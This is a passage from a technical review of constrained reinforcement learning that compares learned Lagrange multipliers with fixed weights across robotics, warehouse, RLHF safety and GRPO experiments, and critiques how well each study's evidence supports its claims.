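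On the Goal task, the PID agents' costs varied little between runs (a standard deviation of 2.1) but averaged 27.5, above the limit of 10.

Tuning gets harder with several constraints. In *LOCU*, Lim and Yoo (2026) trained a simulated ball to roll around a circle while staying inside a boundary and between a minimum and maximum speed. They tried 30 combinations of the three PID coefficients, with five seeds each. Only a narrow range of settings, such as an integral coefficient of 0.001, held the costs reasonably steady near their limits. PID control had looked more robust in earlier tests with a single constraint. The 150 runs are slightly weaker evidence than they appear, because each plotted curve averages over all values of the other two coefficients, which could hide a good combination among bad ones.

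Lim and Yoo trace the problem to how a Lagrangian adds the constraints together. Each constraint has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises its cost fastest. The minimum-speed and maximum-speed constraints have nearly opposite gradients, since speeding up helps satisfy one but works against the other. Suppose two gradients have length 1, both multipliers are 1, and the cosine of the angle between the gradients is −0.9. Their sum then has length √(2 − 1.8), or about 0.45. If the cosine is 0.9 instead, the sum has length of about 1.95. The same multipliers can therefore produce a correction more than four times as strong, depending on the angle between the gradients.

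At each update, LOCU estimates how a small change in the policy would affect the return and every cost. It then solves a small optimisation problem to find the best step that keeps each estimated cost within its limit, rather than adding the constraints together. Before solving this problem, it converts overlapping gradients into perpendicular directions to keep the calculation numerically stable. If some limits are already broken, it looks for a step that reduces all the violations at once.

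When Lim and Yoo tightened the ball's constraints or added near-duplicates of them, LOCU still met every limit and lost about 21% of its return. The other methods lost 13% to 49% of theirs and often broke the limits. PPO with PID control had already failed to follow the circle reliably with only two constraints, so Lim and Yoo left it out of these comparisons. LOCU's guarantees are local because its estimates hold only for small changes.

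None of the competing methods used fixed weights, so the study doesn't show whether fixed weights would have worked any better. Finding good weights would be laborious, because the hardest task, in which a two-legged robot has to reach goals, has six constraints, and testing every combination of five weights per constraint would take 15,625 training runs.

### A warehouse with four constraints

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation*, Sengupta, Liu and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the University of Pennsylvania, applied a learned multiplier to a simulated warehouse that stores goods in containers called totes. People and robots free up space by moving items out of some totes and into others. For each tote, the agent decides whether to leave it alone or send it to a human or robotic station, and whether to empty or fill it.

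The agent maximises the number of totes emptied per hour, subject to limits on the number of large totes, the ratio of totes being emptied to totes being filled, and the queues at human and robotic stations. Training follows the usual multiplier loop, which produces one policy per round.

The multipliers for large totes and robotic stations stayed at zero because the agent met those limits without a penalty. The other two kept oscillating, much like the shop's multiplier. As in the shop, the theory guarantees only that a mixture of the policies from all rounds comes close to meeting the limits. But when Sengupta and colleagues repeated the training with 20 random seeds, it regularly produced single policies that met all four limits, and a warehouse could pick one of those.

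In the reported example, the constrained policy empties 20.5 totes per hour, compared with 9.2 for random decisions and 61.8 for an agent trained without constraints. The unconstrained agent exceeded the limit for human stations by 563, so its policy isn't feasible. The constrained policy stayed 83 below the limit, so it may resemble the shop's policy C, which is feasible but gives up more of the main objective than it has to.

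The study gives the difficulty of choosing weights as a reason for its approach, but it doesn't include a policy trained with well-chosen fixed weights, so it can't show whether fixed weights would have done worse. It does show that the method can produce a usable policy for a fairly realistic simulation, although the simulation leaves out low-level physical details.

### Language models

Developers commonly fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when someone asks for dangerous advice.

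In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Annotators ranked responses separately on each, and also labelled each response safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The team used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, which is meant to give positive values for harmful responses and negative values for harmless ones. They then trained the language model to maximise the reward, while a learned multiplier controlled the weight on the cost. They believe they were the first to combine RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning.

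"Safe RLHF" starts from a hard guardrail, the requirement that every response have a cost of at most zero. This is difficult to enforce by reinforcement learning, so the paper limits the average cost instead, which allows very safe responses to make up for harmful ones. The developer can use a constant d in the formula to require a lower average, which makes harmful responses rarer.

Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for new prompts that provoked harmful answers. Human evaluators judged the fine-tuned model both more helpful and less harmful. Dai and colleagues also report that their method balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than reward shaping, their name for a fixed weight on the cost. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduces a dataset of human preferences, reports that the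 same kind of training lowered the estimated harm of Alpaca-7B's responses to adversarial prompts.

The comparison with fixed weights can be read, on theoretical grounds, as a result about tuning. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, as in the formulation in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). Like the entropy bonus described earlier, this penalty leaves only one best distribution of responses for each multiplier, so the ties in the shop example disappear. If the model is flexible enough, training with the multiplier fixed at its optimal value would lead to exactly the constrained solution. Learning the multiplier is a way to find that value in one run.

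Later researchers have changed nearly every part of this method. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the learned multiplier but caps it. The cap has to be above the optimal multiplier, since a shop that capped λ at 1.5 would use policy A forever. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost as the model generates its response.

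Other work has moved away from limits on the average. HC-RLHF, one of the successors that *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes, requires a guarantee that holds with high confidence. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies to supervised fine-tuning and gives each training example its own limit and multiplier. It uses an augmented Lagrangian and allows some examples to exceed their limits, with a penalty that grows with the square of the excess.

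### Weighting rewards or advantages

Many developers now fine-tune language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation within the group

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely. With several rewards, the developer can add them up and standardise the total, or standardise each reward and add up the resulting advantages. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice matters a great deal when the weights are learned multipliers.

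If the rewards are added first, the effective weight of each one is its multiplier times its standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the total. Suppose that 8 of 16 responses solve a problem and 1 breaks a rule. The standard deviation is 0.5 for success and 0.24 for rule-breaking, so with equal multipliers, success counts about twice as much. If all 16 responses solve the problem, success has no effect and only the rule matters. The balance therefore varies between prompts even if the multipliers stay the same.

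Standardising first removes this effect, but it also makes the correction for a rare violation very strong. In the example, the response that breaks the rule is 3.9 standard deviations above average on that cost. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the method no longer optimises the original Lagrangian exactly. The multiplier also can no longer be read simply as the constraint's shadow price.

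They first compared the two versions in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal, avoid lava and keep its battery charged, with both kinds of violation limited to 1%. When the rewards were added first, violations fell almost to zero and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When the advantages were added, violations rose towards the 1% limit and results varied less between runs.

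The second test used a model with 3 billion parameters that plans a car's path from images. It had to avoid collisions it would be to blame for, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of scenes, while making progress and driving comfortably. The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and any serious violation sets it to zero for that scene:

| Weights | What is added up | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | On drivable area, real scenes |
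|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before this training) | | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| Equal, fixed | Rewards | 0.445 | 0.347 | 62.5% |
| Equal, fixed | Advantages | 0.490 | 0.370 | 66.1% |
| Hand-chosen, fixed | Rewards | 0.463 | 0.350 | 64.3% |
| Hand-chosen, fixed | Advantages | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% |
| Learned | Rewards | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
| Learned | Advantages | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |
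| Learned, with PPO | | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |

Adding advantages beat adding rewards for every type of weight. Learned multipliers also beat fixed weights by a wide margin, but this result is less convincing because the comparison included only two sets of fixed weights. Both left the model worse than before training, which suggests that they were poor choices. A fairer test would train again with the weights fixed at the final multipliers from a constrained run. In the pricing experiments with Shield-SAC, the Lagrangian method was the weak baseline.

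The constrained models also missed their targets. The best one stayed on the drivable area in 92.8% of real scenes, below the target of 99%. The test scenes were chosen to be difficult, so the model may have come closer to the target in training.

In the third test, models of three sizes solved school mathematics problems. The main objective was to keep the reasoning short, with constraints on correctness and on the form of the answer. Girgis's team compared their method with GDPO, which also standardises each reward separately but doesn't learn multipliers. With the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), the constrained version was correct 71.2% of the time and GDPO 62.9%, with answers of about the same length. With the largest (7 billion), the constrained version was correct 88.7% of the time and GDPO 76.8%, but its answers were twice as long. Most users would presumably prefer that trade-off,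 though it isn't a clear win. At that size, PPO with a learned multiplier was correct slightly more often, at 89.1%, but its answers were even longer.

### Evidence about non-convex fronts

Nearly all these experiments measure either how easily a method reaches a chosen constraint level or how steadily it stays there. Neither measurement shows whether a learned multiplier can find policies that no fixed weight can, as people often claim for Lagrangian methods. The experiments in reinforcement learning are poorly suited to testing this claim.

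Each point on the fronts that Spoor and colleagues plotted comes from a fixed multiplier. If every run had found the best policy for its multiplier, an unsupported policy like B could never appear, however many multipliers they tried. The automatic updates ended up close to these fronts. Theory predicts this for agents that can randomise, but the result would look the same if some limits had better policies that none of the methods can find.

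On the hopping robot's front, return rises steeply with cost up to about 25, more slowly up to about 300, and then steeply again. Exact solutions couldn't produce this shape, because a front made of supported points can only get flatter as the allowed cost rises. The second steep part must therefore have another cause, such as runs that didn't find the best policy or the smoothing of the curve.

Another possible cause is that Spoor and colleagues rescale the gradients so that return and cost have equal influence when the multiplier is 1. The true weight on cost then changes as the policy learns, even when the multiplier is fixed, so these runs don't optimize a pure weighted sum.

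Averages can also mislead in the other direction. Averaging returns over many rounds of the shop's training loop would give the returns of the 60/40 mixture, although every individual policy was A or C. Averaging over ten runs would give the same result if six ended at A and four at C. Published results usually average over both rounds and runs.

A fixed-weight run can also get stuck at a policy like B because no small step improves it. Training has then failed to optimize the weighted sum, but the result would look like evidence that optimizing a weighted sum can produce an unsupported point.

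The cosine-sine problem is still the clearest demonstration that an adaptive method can achieve more than a fixed penalty. But it has only one variable and no randomness, and the advantage came from the damping.

A direct test in reinforcement learning would need a ban on randomising and an MDP small enough to list every deterministic policy, with at least one of them unsupported. The experimenter would have to solve each training problem exactly and examine individual policies instead of averages. In the shop with a floor of 18, an augmented Lagrangian with a large enough penalty should find B, while a plain Lagrangian should not.
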